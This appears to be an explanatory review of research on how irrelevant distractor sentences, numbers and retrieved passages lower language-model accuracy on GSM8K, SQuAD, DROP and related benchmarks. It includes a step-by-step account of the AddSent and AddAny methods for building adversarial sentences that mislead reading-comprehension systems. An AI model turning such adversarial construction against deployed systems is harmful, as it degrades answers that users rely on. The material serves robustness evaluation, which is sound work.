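# Irrelevant distractors and language-model reasoning: should the noise in training match the noise at test?

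## What are irrelevant distractors, and how is a noise level measured?

Irrelevant distractors are pieces of text that accompany a question but have no bearing on its answer. Language models often answer worse when such text is present. For example, suppose Maria buys a bar of French soap that costs 8 dollars and lasts two months. How much will she spend on soap in a year? She needs six bars, so the answer is 48 dollars. The answer stays the same if a sentence added before the question says that every 10 months, Maria's neighbor buys a new shampoo and moisturizer. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave this version to an OpenAI model, with a prompt that had it split the problem into smaller ones. The model applied the 10 months to the soap, computing 8 × 10 = 80 dollars every ten months and then 80 × 12 = 960 dollars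 a year.

With a plainer step-by-step prompt, the output was 96 dollars, or 8 × 12. This calculation doesn't use the 10, but it leaves out the two months. So an irrelevant sentence can spoil an answer even when its number isn't used.

A distractor is a sentence, number, variable or passage that someone adds to an input without changing the correct answer. Keeping the answer the same is the most important condition, because it lets researchers grade both versions against the same answer key, but they have to check that it holds. Shi and colleagues checked by hand that their added sentences didn't change the solutions. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, use whole Wikipedia passages as distractors, and used a second language model to remove any passage that contained the answer in different words. A clean input has no added distractors. An input's noise level is how much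 irrelevant material it contains and how hard that material is to distinguish from the relevant material.

### Three datasets and two scores

Researchers usually add distractors to an existing dataset instead of writing new questions, and they often use one of three datasets.

The problem about Maria's soap comes from GSM8K, which *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes as 8,500 grade-school word problems with solutions in ordinary language. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) tests reading with 107,785 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. Every answer is a span, a stretch of words taken from the paragraph. In one example, the paragraph explains that precipitation "falls under gravity", the question is what causes precipitation to fall, and the answer is "gravity".

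Questions in *DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019) require a reader to add, subtract, count or sort information in a paragraph. In one example, a painting with a high estimate of $12 million sells for $16.3 million, and the reader must work out the difference, $4.3 million. The passages run to about 200 words, and the team looked for ones with many numbers, such as reports of American football games. In a sample of 350 questions, a reader needed on average only about two spans of the passage to find the answer. A DROP passage therefore contains many irrelevant numbers even before anyone adds a distractor. "Clean" means only that nobody has added one, so a clean passage can still include text that doesn't bear on the question.

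Exact match (EM) is the share of answers identical to the reference answer after the scorer removes articles and makes other small adjustments. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If P is the share of the model's words that occur in the reference and R is the share of the reference's words that occur in the model's answer, then F1 = 2PR / (P + R). If the SQuAD reference is "within a cloud" and the model answers "a cloud", then without the articles P is 1 and R is 0.5, so F1 is 0.67 and exact match is 0. For DROP, Dua and colleagues added a rule that F1 is zero whenever the numbers disagree. Without it, "9 yards" would score 0.5 against a reference of "12 yards", so a model that took its number from the wrong sentence would still get partial credit.

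### What changes when noise changes

The number of distractors is the easiest dimension of noise to measure. *Power in Numbers* (2024) adds zero to five adversarial sentences to SQuAD paragraphs. These sentences look like answers to the question but aren't. In arithmetic, the natural unit to count is a quantity. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) generates word problems from a graph in which each node is a quantity and each edge is a dependency between quantities. One path through the graph leads to the answer, and the nodes added off that path are distractors. For problems with two reasoning steps, up to two distractor nodes count as light noise, three or four as medium, and five or more as hard.

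A count of distractors doesn't show how long the rest of the input is, so some researchers use shares instead. Gao and colleagues fix the length of the input, at 128,000 tokens in their main experiments (a token is a word or a piece of one). They include one passage that contains the answer and fill the remainder with distractors. They vary the proportion of hard distractors, which are passages that a keyword search ranks as relevant to the question although they lack the answer. The rest is either random Wikipedia text or a repeated filler line about green grass and blue sky. Nearly all of the input is irrelevant at every setting, and only the portion that looks relevant changes.

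Similarity is the messiest dimension, since everyone has a different yardstick for it. Shi and colleagues vary three ingredients of the added sentence:

- whether it keeps to the topic of the problem;
- whether it names someone connected with a character in the problem ("Maria's neighbor") or a stranger;
- whether its number lies within a factor of ten of some number in the problem or its solution.

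Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, surround a target problem with other complete problems. If the target is about Julia's scones, a low-similarity distractor is about Gavin's catches, and a high-similarity one is about Julia's cookies. Both distractors require different operations from the target. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) computes similarity instead of using hand-made categories. It converts the question and the distractor into vectors, called sentence embeddings, and measures how close the two vectors are. Accuracy falls as the vectors get closer.

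A distractor can be similar to the question without being similar to the relevant facts, and vice versa. Similarity also doesn't always hurt performance. With the number of problems fixed at ten, raising similarity from low to high lowered the accuracy of Gupta and colleagues' models from 87.8 to 79.7 percent on arithmetic, but didn't lower it on a task where they had to trace a chain of named substances back to its start. In that task, the names in the question still identify the right chain, however much the other chains resemble it. Similarity seems to hurt when it obscures the cues that identify the relevant material.

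The same distractor can appear in different positions. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) tests a SQuAD model with the misleading sentence at the end, at the beginning, and at a random place inside the paragraph. *NanoKnow* (2026) instead moves the passage containing the answer among distractor documents, and finds that the language model nanochat answers best when that passage is next to the question and worst when it is between distractors.

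Finally, distractors differ in whether they are linked to the relevant quantities. One of the problems that Yang and colleagues generate asks how many Meat Markets there are on the Arts Campus. The Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets, the Science Park has one more Zion Market than that, and the Arts Campus has four times as many Meat Markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets. One distractor is the number of T&T Supermarkets on the Engineering Campus, which is given as 4 and has no link to any other quantity. Another is the number of Seafood Supermarkets on the Arts Campus, which is the sum of the three relevant quantities, though none of them depends on it. A solver can discard the first distractor at a glance, but to discard the second it has to work out which quantities depend on which.

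### Why "more noise" is ambiguous

Studies can raise the noise level in quite different ways. *Power in Numbers* goes from one adversarial sentence to five, which increases the number of distractors and their share of the input, and makes the paragraph longer. Gao and colleagues go from 10 to 90 percent hard distractors by replacing harmless passages with misleading ones, so the length stays the same.

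In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026), the task is to retrieve a number from a text full of distractors. Accuracy stayed at 100 percent with 20, 50 or 100 distractors when these were dissimilar to the relevant sentence or carried a different label, such as "backup code". When the distractors repeated the wording of the relevant sentence and changed only the number, accuracy was at or near zero with as few as 20. Such sentences may not be distractors in the strict sense, since they seem to contradict the evidence rather than be irrelevant to it. The harmless cases are more informative here because they show that a hundred distractors can add no noise, if noise is measured by its effect on accuracy.

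Input length is also a confound. Gao and colleagues shortened inputs in steps from 131,000 tokens, removing hard distractors in one version and random ones in the other. Down to 47,000 tokens, performance improved about equally in both, although the share of hard distractors fell from 80 to 44 percent in the first and rose from 20 to 56 percent in the second. The improvement over that range therefore came from shortening the input. The results diverged only at the end, when the first version had almost no hard distractors and the second had almost only hard ones. An experiment that lets the input grow as distractors are added therefore measures the combined effect of distractors and length, unless it controls for length.

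Even the labels for noise levels are difficult to compare. Yang and colleagues divide their own problems into light, medium and hard groups of equal size. They also cap the size of the graph, so a longer solution leaves less room for distractors. "Hard" may therefore mean a different number of distractors at two reasoning steps than at five.

A claim that noise in training should resemble noise at test is incomplete without a dimension on which to compare them. For example, a training set could match its test in the number of distractors but have them all at the end of the passage, while the test distractors are scattered throughout.

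### Other things that go by the name of noise

Machine-learning researchers also use "noise" to mean wrong labels, where a training example's reference answer is false, whereas a distractor leaves the answer true. The distinction is less clear for worked solutions, which many training sets and prompts include, because they can contain bad steps.

Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024) contrast noisy questions with noisy rationales in *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* Their example asks for 86 + 57 in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8. The noisy question includes a remark that 6 + 6 = 12 in base 10, which is true but useless. In the noisy rationale, the question stays clean, but the worked solution has a stray step in the middle, such as 13 + 8 = 21, and still reaches the correct final answer. They also test solutions that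 break off to list the five oceans. This list is as irrelevant as the details about Maria's neighbor, but it appears in the reasoning the model is supposed to imitate, not in the problem. Their "noise ratio" controls how many such steps a solution contains, so it is not a noise level as defined above.

Havrilla and Iyer (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, use terms even closer to those of distractor research, but they study something else. Their "dataset noise level" is the fraction of training examples with any corruption, and their "noise intensity" is the amount of corruption within each. They corrupt the written-out steps of a calculation, by flipping digits or deleting lines, but never the numbers that the model receives as input. They find that a model can learn addition perfectly with 70 percent of the digits in those steps corrupted. This result is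 about errors in worked examples and should not be cited as evidence that irrelevant sentences have little effect on models.

### Where noise can enter

Distractors can appear in the text a model receives at several stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token over a huge general collection of text. Continued pre-training further trains all the weights (the numerical settings that training adjusts) of a pre-trained model, before or in place of any training for a specific task. Fine-tuning trains the model on examples of the task it will face at test. The weights then stay fixed, but distractors can still appear in the test input itself or in the few solved examples that the prompt may include before the real question. In one such example from Shi and colleagues, Elsa has 5 apples, Anna has 2 more than Elsa, and Liz has 4 peaches. The solution counts 12 apples between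 Elsa and Anna and leaves out the peaches.

A noise level is easier to measure at some of these stages than at others. In a fine-tuning set, one can count the irrelevant sentences per problem. Most pre-training text has no question attached, so its sentences can't be classed as relevant or irrelevant. To control noise at that stage, an experimenter has to construct text in which relevance is well defined.

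Whoever builds such a training set has to pick a noise level, usually with some idea of how noisy the eventual inputs will be. A hypothesis from 2022 holds that the noise in training should resemble the noise of the eventual task. But training at or above the heaviest noise expected may work just as well on less noisy inputs as training at their own noise level.

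## How much do distractor sentences hurt reading comprehension?

Adding one irrelevant sentence to a paragraph cut the average F1 of sixteen reading-comprehension systems from 75.4 to 36.4 (Jia and Liang, 2017, *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*). Later work on distractors has reused Jia and Liang's method and test sentences.

The best SQuAD system at the time had an F1 of 84.7, close to the 91.2 that people scored. Jia and Liang doubted that such a score required much understanding, because a system can answer many SQuAD questions by looking for a phrase of the right type, such as a city or a date, near words that also occur in the question. They tested this by adding a sentence to the passage that contains words from the question and a phrase of the right type but is about something else.

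### Building a sentence that looks like an answer

Their main method, AddSent, starts from the question. One of their examples is "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. A program alters the question so that the correct answer no longer fits it. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database, and swaps names and numbers for similar ones. Here "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
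2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one. Jia and Liang drew up 26 types and gave each a fixed fake answer. The real answer here is a proper noun, for which the fake is "Central Park".
3. About 50 hand-written rules combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers each correct the statement, which gives up to five versions. Three others throw out any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the correct answer.

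AddSent then adds each approved sentence in turn to the end of the paragraph and keeps the one that produces the model's worst answer. A milder variant, AddOneSent, adds one approved sentence at random, without running the model.

In another of their examples, a paragraph about Peyton Manning mentions that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question asks which quarterback was 38 in that game. A system called BiDAF answered correctly at first, but changed its answer to "Jeff Dean" when this sentence was added to the end of the paragraph: "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." The added sentence has a quarterback, a number and a numbered bowl game, but neither the number nor the game matches the question.

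AddAny adds words that don't have to form a sentence. It starts with ten random common words and goes through them one at a time. For each, it tries 20 other common words and every word of the question as replacements, and keeps whichever word most reduces the model's expected F1, calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. The result is gibberish full of words from the question. AddCommon runs the same search with common words only.

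### What happened to the scores

Jia and Liang randomly sampled 1,000 questions from SQuAD's development set. They designed the attacks using four systems (BiDAF and Match-LSTM, each as a single model and as an ensemble) and held out twelve others to check that the results weren't specific to those four. The table shows F1 scores for five of the sixteen systems, along with the overall average and the human scores.

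| | Clean | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet, ensemble | 81.1 | 39.4 | 49.8 |
| BiDAF, ensemble | 80.0 | 34.2 | 46.9 |
| Mnemonic Reader, single | 78.5 | 46.6 | 56.0 |
| Match-LSTM, single | 71.4 | 27.3 | 39.0 |
| Logistic regression | 50.4 | 23.2 | 30.4 |
| Average of all sixteen | 75.4 | 36.4 | 46.6 |
| Humans | 92.6 | 79.5 | 89.2 |

Every system's score fell substantially when distractors were added, and the ranking on clean paragraphs did not reliably predict the ranking with distractors. ReasoNet had the highest clean score but lost almost 42 points, while Mnemonic Reader started lower and lost 32. Jia and Liang suspected that one layer of Mnemonic Reader, which relates distant parts of the paragraph to each other, helped it gather evidence for the correct answer.

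Human scores fell 13 points under AddSent, mostly because of the scoring method. AddSent takes the worst result over up to five versions of a paragraph, and people make occasional mistakes even on clean text, so more versions make a mistake more likely. AddOneSent uses only one version, and people lost 3.4 points on it while the systems lost almost 29. For the same reason, AddOneSent is the fairer measure of how much one distractor sentence hurts a model.

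Models and people also make different errors. Jia and Liang looked at questions that the four main systems had answered correctly before AddSent and incorrectly after it. In 96.6 percent of these cases, the wrong answer came from the added sentence. For people the share was 27.3 percent, so the distractor did not cause most human errors. Jia and Liang also checked 100 failures by the BiDAF ensemble by hand and found only one in which the added sentence could pass for a real answer to the question. In that case, the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic".

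The systems did better when the question repeated the paragraph's wording. Of the questions that the BiDAF ensemble still answered correctly after a distractor was added, 41.5 percent shared four consecutive words with the original paragraph, compared with 21 percent of those it now got wrong. The systems also did better on short questions. Changing one word of a short question can remove most of its resemblance to the original, whereas a long question keeps many of its words. Both patterns are consistent with a system that chooses the sentence sharing the most words with the question.

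AddAny lowered the average score of the four main systems even further, from 75.7 to 6.7, but its word strings were specific to the model they targeted. Strings that reduced the BiDAF ensemble to 2.7 left the two versions of Match-LSTM at about 50. AddSent's sentences transferred much better, and those chosen against the BiDAF ensemble reduced Match-LSTM to about 33. This difference suggests that AddAny exploits quirks of a single network, while AddSent exploits a weakness the systems share.

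These numbers describe a hard case, because Jia and Liang built the irrelevant sentences to resemble an answer, and AddSent also selects the most harmful version. Even AddCommon, which doesn't draw on the question's words and still brought the four systems down to 46.1, searches for the most harmful combination. None of the four attacks adds an ordinary sentence picked at random, so the experiment can't show how much typical irrelevant text lowers scores. It does show that a system can score high on clean paragraphs and still be unable to tell an answer from a lookalike. Jia and Liang also retrained one system on such sentences, which helped mainly against sentences of the same design.

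Distractor sentences also lowered the scores of pre-trained models, but by less. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2019) reports that BERT, which Google had pre-trained on general text, scored 91.4 F1 on clean SQuAD, 71.1 with AddOneSent and 61.0 with AddSent. The drop with AddOneSent was 20 points, compared with 33 for the BiDAF ensemble two years earlier. The paper also lists a system called KAR, which scored 8 points below BERT on clean text but slightly above it with AddOneSent. KAR draws on WordNet, which also supplies AddSent's antonyms, and this may explain part of its advantage.

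### From planted sentences to retrieved passages

Systems of that generation were trained only to answer SQuAD questions, using tens of thousands of examples, so their scores are weak evidence about current language models. Distractors now matter most in retrieval-augmented generation, where a retriever searches for passages relevant to a question and a language model answers with those passages in its prompt. The search results already contain distractors, in the form of passages on the right subject that lack the answer. Researchers still write distractors too, and a language model can now do the work of AddSent's rules and crowdworkers. *Lost in the Noise*, for example, prompts a model to write a long document that echoes the problem's surface details and typical pitfalls but leaves the correct answer unchanged.

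Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) propose a way to score such passages in *The Distracting Effect*. They give a model a question and one passage that lacks the answer, and instruct it to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage doesn't contain one. The distracting effect of passage p for question q is the probability that the model fails to abstain:

DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

A model might ignore the instruction and answer from memory, which would inflate the score. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use the score mainly to rank passages for the same question, since memory should affect all of those passages equally. The rankings were similar across models, though the scores can differ widely. One passage scored 0.97 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and 0.04 for one with 70 billion.

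The researchers then put the passage with the answer back into the prompt and added one distracting passage. They tested seven open models, ranging from 3 to 70 billion parameters, on questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia. They counted a distracting passage as weak if its score was below 0.2 and hard if it was above 0.8. Weak passages lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 percentage points, and hard ones lowered it by about 6 to 11. The largest model's accuracy fell from 81.1 percent to 80.1 percent with a weak passage and 75.2 percent with a hard one. Qwen-2.5-3B fell from 80.9 percent to 75.5 percent with a weak passage and 69.4 percent with a hard one.

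Even the weak distractors here are related to the question. One example asks which movie has the song "On the Road Again" (*Honeysuckle Rose*). The weak passage discusses other Willie Nelson songs in other films, and Falcon-3-3B still answered correctly. The hard passage reports a popular but mistaken belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, and with this passage in the prompt, the model named that film. Amiraz and colleagues also had a language model write several kinds of distracting passage. Those that only covered a related topic were the least distracting on average. The most distracting were those that offered a wrong answer with a disclaimer, such as "may have been". As with AddSent's fake answers, a passage that offers a plausible wrong answer seems to do more harm than one that only shares the question's topic.

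Like the AddSent results, the accuracy figures measure how much a hard passage lowers accuracy, but not how often a model will encounter one. The cutoffs apply to each model's own scores, so a hard passage for the 70-billion-parameter model is one that already misled that model when it was the only passage in the prompt.

Passages that assert a wrong answer outright can reduce accuracy more. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) reports that accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 35.09 to 22.81 percent when one retrieved document was altered to conflict with the correct answer. That document contradicts the evidence, so it isn't strictly a distractor. The sample may also be tiny, since the percentages match 20 and 13 correct answers out of 57.

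### Random passages against similar ones

Amiraz and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Cuconasu and others that random passages don't lower answer quality but related ones do. The full results of Gao and colleagues let us check this on long inputs. The table gives accuracy at 128,000 tokens when every distractor is of one kind: the repeated line about grass and sky, random Wikipedia passages, or passages that resemble the question. Answering a question from Natural Questions usually takes one fact, while HotpotQA questions require combining several.

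| | Natural Questions: filler | random | similar | HotpotQA: filler | random | similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55.5 | 30.5 | 23.0 | 51.0 | 26.0 | 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0 | 44.5 | 32.0 | 68.5 | 24.5 | 19.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.0 | 82.5 | 62.5 | 70.0 | 49.0 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 91.5 | 91.5 | 76.5 | 90.0 | 69.0 | 69.5 |

The 2024 finding holds for the largest model on Natural Questions, where random passages did not lower its score and similar ones lowered it by 15 points. It fails for the two smallest models, which lost more than 20 points with random passages alone. On HotpotQA, it fails for all four. The two larger models did about as badly with random passages as with similar ones (with 200 questions per setting, a difference of a point or two means little). One possible reason is that the second fact needed to answer a HotpotQA question may share few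 words with the question, which would make it no easier to find among random passages than among similar ones.

These results depend heavily on input length, and a small amount of random text does little harm. In inputs of 4,000 tokens, Qwen3-Next-80B scored 88.5 percent on HotpotQA with filler, 85.0 with random passages and 81.5 with similar ones.

Even a small share of similar passages lowers scores considerably. On Natural Questions at the full length, replacing 10 percent of the random passages with similar ones lowered Qwen3-Next-80B's score from 91.5 to 82.0 percent. Replacing the other 90 percent as well lowered it only to 76.5 percent.

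*MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these measurements, found much smaller effects. It used 270 questions about long documents, such as reports and research papers, and added two or four other documents of 10 to 40 pages each. The added documents were either similar, covering the same topic without containing the answer, or unrelated, taken from the similar documents of other questions. The two sets therefore came from the same sources and had comparable lengths. gpt-5-mini answered 76.3 percent of the questions correctly with the source document alone, 74.8 percent with four unrelated documents added, and 70.7 percent with four similar ones, a net loss of 15 questions. Across both quantities of added text, the difference between similar and unrelated documents was statistically significant for this model (p = 0.016).

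The results for the other two models are less clear. grok-4.3's score fell from 74.4 percent to 68.2 percent with four similar documents and to 70.7 percent with four unrelated ones, but with two added documents it scored slightly higher when they were similar. gemini-3.5-flash stayed between 71 and 74 percent throughout. Luo and colleagues ran each setting once and describe their result as directional. They also matched input lengths only approximately. With two added documents, the typical input was about 11 percent longer in characters in the similar condition than in the unrelated one.

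It isn't clear why these losses are so much smaller than those in the table. The longest inputs, at more than 360,000 characters, are similar in order of magnitude to those of Gao and colleagues. But they contain four rival documents instead of about a thousand short passages, and the models are newer. Two of the models, gpt-5-mini and gemini-3.5-flash, also ran with a reasoning setting, which has them work through a problem before answering. Luo and colleagues suggest tests with eight added documents, which would show whether the number of rival documents explains the difference.

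Better search can make irrelevant passages more distracting. Amiraz and colleagues found that the higher a retriever ranked an irrelevant passage, the more distracting it was. Reranking, in which a second model re-sorts the search results, made the irrelevant passages among the top five even more distracting, probably because a passage has to look like an answer to rank highly at both stages. Upgrading the search component can therefore change the noise a model faces, even if the number of passages stays the same. A team that had matched its training passages to the old component would then have to match them again, unless it had trained on harder passages from the start.

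## How much do irrelevant numbers and facts hurt reasoning?

Adding one irrelevant sentence to grade-school word problems lowered the accuracy of Codex, an OpenAI model, from 95 to 72.4 percent. The result comes from GSM-IC, a dataset Shi and colleagues built from problems like the one about Maria's soap. On later benchmarks, the loss ranges from zero to more than 60 points.

### One sentence from a template

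Shi and colleagues took 1,000 problems from GSM8K's training set and kept 100 that at least one of their prompts had solved. Sixty of these need two reasoning steps, and the rest need up to seven. The team then wrote sentence templates with blanks for a person and a number, and put one filled-in sentence before each problem's question. In one problem, the task is to find how many more tickets Jeanne must buy to go on three rides. The on-topic template has someone riding a number of kilometers to the bus station every day, and the off-topic template gives someone's shoe size. In either template, the person can be Jeanne's neighbor or a stranger called Ada, and the number can be 8 or 5,000. These combinations produced 58,052 problems, and the team tested models on a sample of 4,000.

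The table shows accuracy in percent for Codex and GPT-3.5. In the last column, a problem counts as solved only if the model solved every version of it.

| | Clean | With one irrelevant sentence | All versions solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, step-by-step example | 95.0 | 72.4 | 6.0 |
| Codex, example split into subproblems | 94.0 | 77.5 | 18.0 |
| Codex, example solved by a program | 83.0 | 54.4 | 5.0 |
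| Codex, no example | 44.0 | 29.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-3.5, step-by-step example | 80.0 | 68.4 | 9.0 |
| GPT-3.5, example split into subproblems | 81.0 | 76.3 | 5.0 |

The last column is a harsh measure because the sample has about 40 versions of each problem. A model with an independent 98 percent chance of solving each version would still fail at least one version of more than half the problems.

The clean scores are probably inflated, because the set includes only problems that had already been solved with at least one prompt. On a broader sample of GSM8K, Codex scored 60.3 percent with the same step-by-step example. Some of the hundred problems may have been solved by luck, and any change of wording would have led to a wrong answer. Without a control that rewords the problems without adding irrelevant information, it's hard to tell how much of the 23-point loss is due to irrelevance.

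The comparisons between kinds of sentence don't have this weakness, since every version contains an added sentence. With the step-by-step example, Codex solved 80.7 percent of problems when the added sentence was off-topic and 63.1 percent when it was on-topic. Names mattered less. Codex solved 76.6 percent when the sentence named a stranger and 68.3 percent when it named someone connected to a character. The size of the number mattered least, with 74.6 percent solved when it was far from the problem's numbers and 70.2 percent when it was close. These effects depend on the model and prompt. With the same example, names made no real difference to GPT-3.5, and topic hardly mattered to GPT-3.5 when the example was split into subproblems.

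Distractor sentences made from templates can be easy to recognize as irrelevant. In another GSM-IC problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years. The question is how old Jessica is now. The added sentence says that twenty years ago, Claire's father was three times Jessica's age, which would make him 14 when Claire was born. In *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) object that the father is a new character with no role in the question, and that a solver who notices this pattern can skip such sentences without understanding the problem.

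Their own method has a language model write a distractor about things already in the problem, then criticize and rewrite it. In one resulting problem, Albert buys two large pizzas with 16 slices each and two small ones with 8 slices each, and eats them all. The distractor is that a medium pizza has 12 slices. It has the same form as the useful facts, and the solver has to notice that Albert didn't buy a medium pizza.

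### GSM-NoOp and its smaller kiwis

Researchers at Apple reported much larger losses with these more closely connected distractors. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates with variable names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. For another set, GSM-NoOp, they added a clause that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer (in programming, a "no-op" is an instruction that does nothing).

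In the main example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, each with eight solved GSM8K problems in the prompt. The table gives the average accuracy of nine of them. The middle column shows accuracy on a harder set of problems with two extra clauses that affect the answer, such as a 25 percent discount on phone bills above $10.

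| | GSM-Symbolic | Two more relevant clauses | One irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| Phi-3-medium | 82.5 | 53.1 | 29.4 |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.3 | 50.0 | 10.8 | 15.9 |

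For all but the last of these models, one irrelevant clause hurt performance more than two relevant ones. The problems with two relevant clauses are longer too, so extra length can't explain the losses. The weakest models show the opposite pattern, probably because they can't handle the additional steps.

The paper reports a drop of up to 65 percent, which matches Phi-3-mini's fall from 83.7 on the original GSM8K test to 18.0. That fall combines the effect of the irrelevant clause with that of new names and numbers. Measured against GSM-Symbolic, where the names and numbers are also new, the fall is 62.7 points.

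Solved examples didn't help much either. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave Llama3-8B eight solved versions of the test question without the irrelevant clause, and its score stayed within the normal variation. Eight solved GSM-NoOp problems, whose solutions ignore the added clause, didn't change Llama3-8B's score and slightly lowered that of a Phi-3 model. Some weaker models did improve a lot when given solved versions of the test question. On GSM-IC, by contrast, a single solved example with a distractor had raised Codex's accuracy by a few points.

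Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns from training instead of reasoning. Part of their evidence has since weakened, but not the part about distractors. The weakened part is their finding that scores fall when only the names and numbers change. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-ran that comparison on 20 of the models with a test that allows for some questions being harder than others. They found a statistically significant change for only 8, and larger numbers in the new versions accounted for half of those. They did not study GSM-NoOp, the set with distractors. Most of the losses on GSM-NoOp are far larger than the ones they questioned, and comparing it with GSM-Symbolic is less exposed to the problem of larger numbers because both sets come from the same templates.

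### Is the clause really irrelevant?

A more serious objection is that people usually mention a detail because it matters, so a reader may reasonably assume it does. If so, GSM-NoOp partly measures a disagreement about what the question means.

This objection applies to some of the published examples more than others. In one, a customer buys 10 loaves of sourdough at $9 each and 10 muffins at $3 each. The question is how much more the loaves cost than the muffins if the customer plans to give away three loaves and two muffins. The correct answer in the key is $60, since the customer still pays for the donated items. Both o1 models left those items out and answered $39. They were wrong on a strict reading, but the "if" ties the donation to the question, and a person might well think they were meant to take it into account. The mistake in the kiwi example is harder to excuse, because small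 kiwis still count toward the total.

Neither Shi and colleagues nor Mirzadeh and colleagues collected human answers, which could settle how misleading these clauses are. Shi and colleagues do cite psychology studies from 1979 to 2002 in which irrelevant information made some children and even adults worse at solving problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that a grade-school student with real understanding wouldn't be confused by a change of names, but they didn't test students on that or on the added clauses. A 30-point loss is hard to interpret without knowing whether people would lose 2 points or 20 on the same questions.

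*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tests the objection with newer models. Apple hadn't released the GSM-NoOp questions, so the experiment used new ones:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an irrelevant clause for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, following the three published examples. After malformed clauses were dropped, 945 remained.
2. GPT-5.5 labeled each clause as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant. Only 117 of the 945 passed as truly irrelevant, even though the prompt had told the first model to avoid ambiguity.
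3. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the questions, again with eight solved problems in the prompt.

With all 945 clauses, the drop reported in the post was close to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had found. It was between 0 and 2 points with the 117 clauses that passed the audit, and was not distinguishable from zero for any of the models.

The post concludes that the old findings no longer describe frontier models. But the GPT-4o version in this test dates from 2024, and its loss on the audited questions was also close to zero. So the choice of clauses seems to matter more here than the model's age.

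The strength of this result depends on the audit, which has some problems. A solver also has to decide whether a clause is relevant, so an audit by a language model may remove the clauses that language models find confusing, including some that are irrelevant. For example, the audit kept a clause saying that Luis took three unpaid days off in February, in a question about a later total, but rejected one saying that the items were on sale for €12 "last month". Both describe a past month, and it isn't obvious why only the second should be ambiguous. When Claude Opus did the audit instead, it kept 36 percent of the clauses, and the two auditors agreed only weakly (a kappa of 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The losses under Opus's labels were also indistinguishable from zero, which supports the post's case. But with only 117 questions under the stricter audit, a real loss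 of a few points could go unnoticed.

The objection probably explains a good part of the GSM-NoOp losses, but measuring how much would require the original questions and some human answers. It also matters for training, because a model fine-tuned on problems with ambiguous clauses, all marked as irrelevant, might learn to ignore discounts and corrections that do count in other problems. Its training data would contain wrong labels as well as distractors, so comparing the noise levels in training and test would mean little.

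### Related quantities in Bangla

Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (2026), in *†DAGGER*, found similarly large losses in Bangla. Their benchmark, DistractMath-BN, starts from the Bangla versions of two sets of word problems, 250 from MGSM and 1,000 from MSVAMP. A language model wrote three new versions of each problem, one for every kind of distractor:

- A related-entity distractor gives a quantity of the same thing for someone else. In the kiwi problem, it might say that Oliver's brother picked 30 kiwis.
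- An orthogonal-attribute distractor gives another property of the same thing, such as the weight of each kiwi.
- A null-effect distractor describes an event that changes nothing, such as Oliver planning to pick 12 more kiwis and then staying at home.

The finished problems contain 2.7 distractors on average. The standard models received five solved examples, and the two Qwen 3 models, which reason at length before answering, received a higher output limit. The table gives accuracy in percent.

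| | MGSM: clean | with distractors | MSVAMP: clean | with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 38.4 | 13.7 | 53.7 | 13.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.4 | 23.2 | 53.9 | 35.8 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 49.2 | 22.2 | 54.7 | 26.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.8 | 26.3 | 60.7 | 28.8 |
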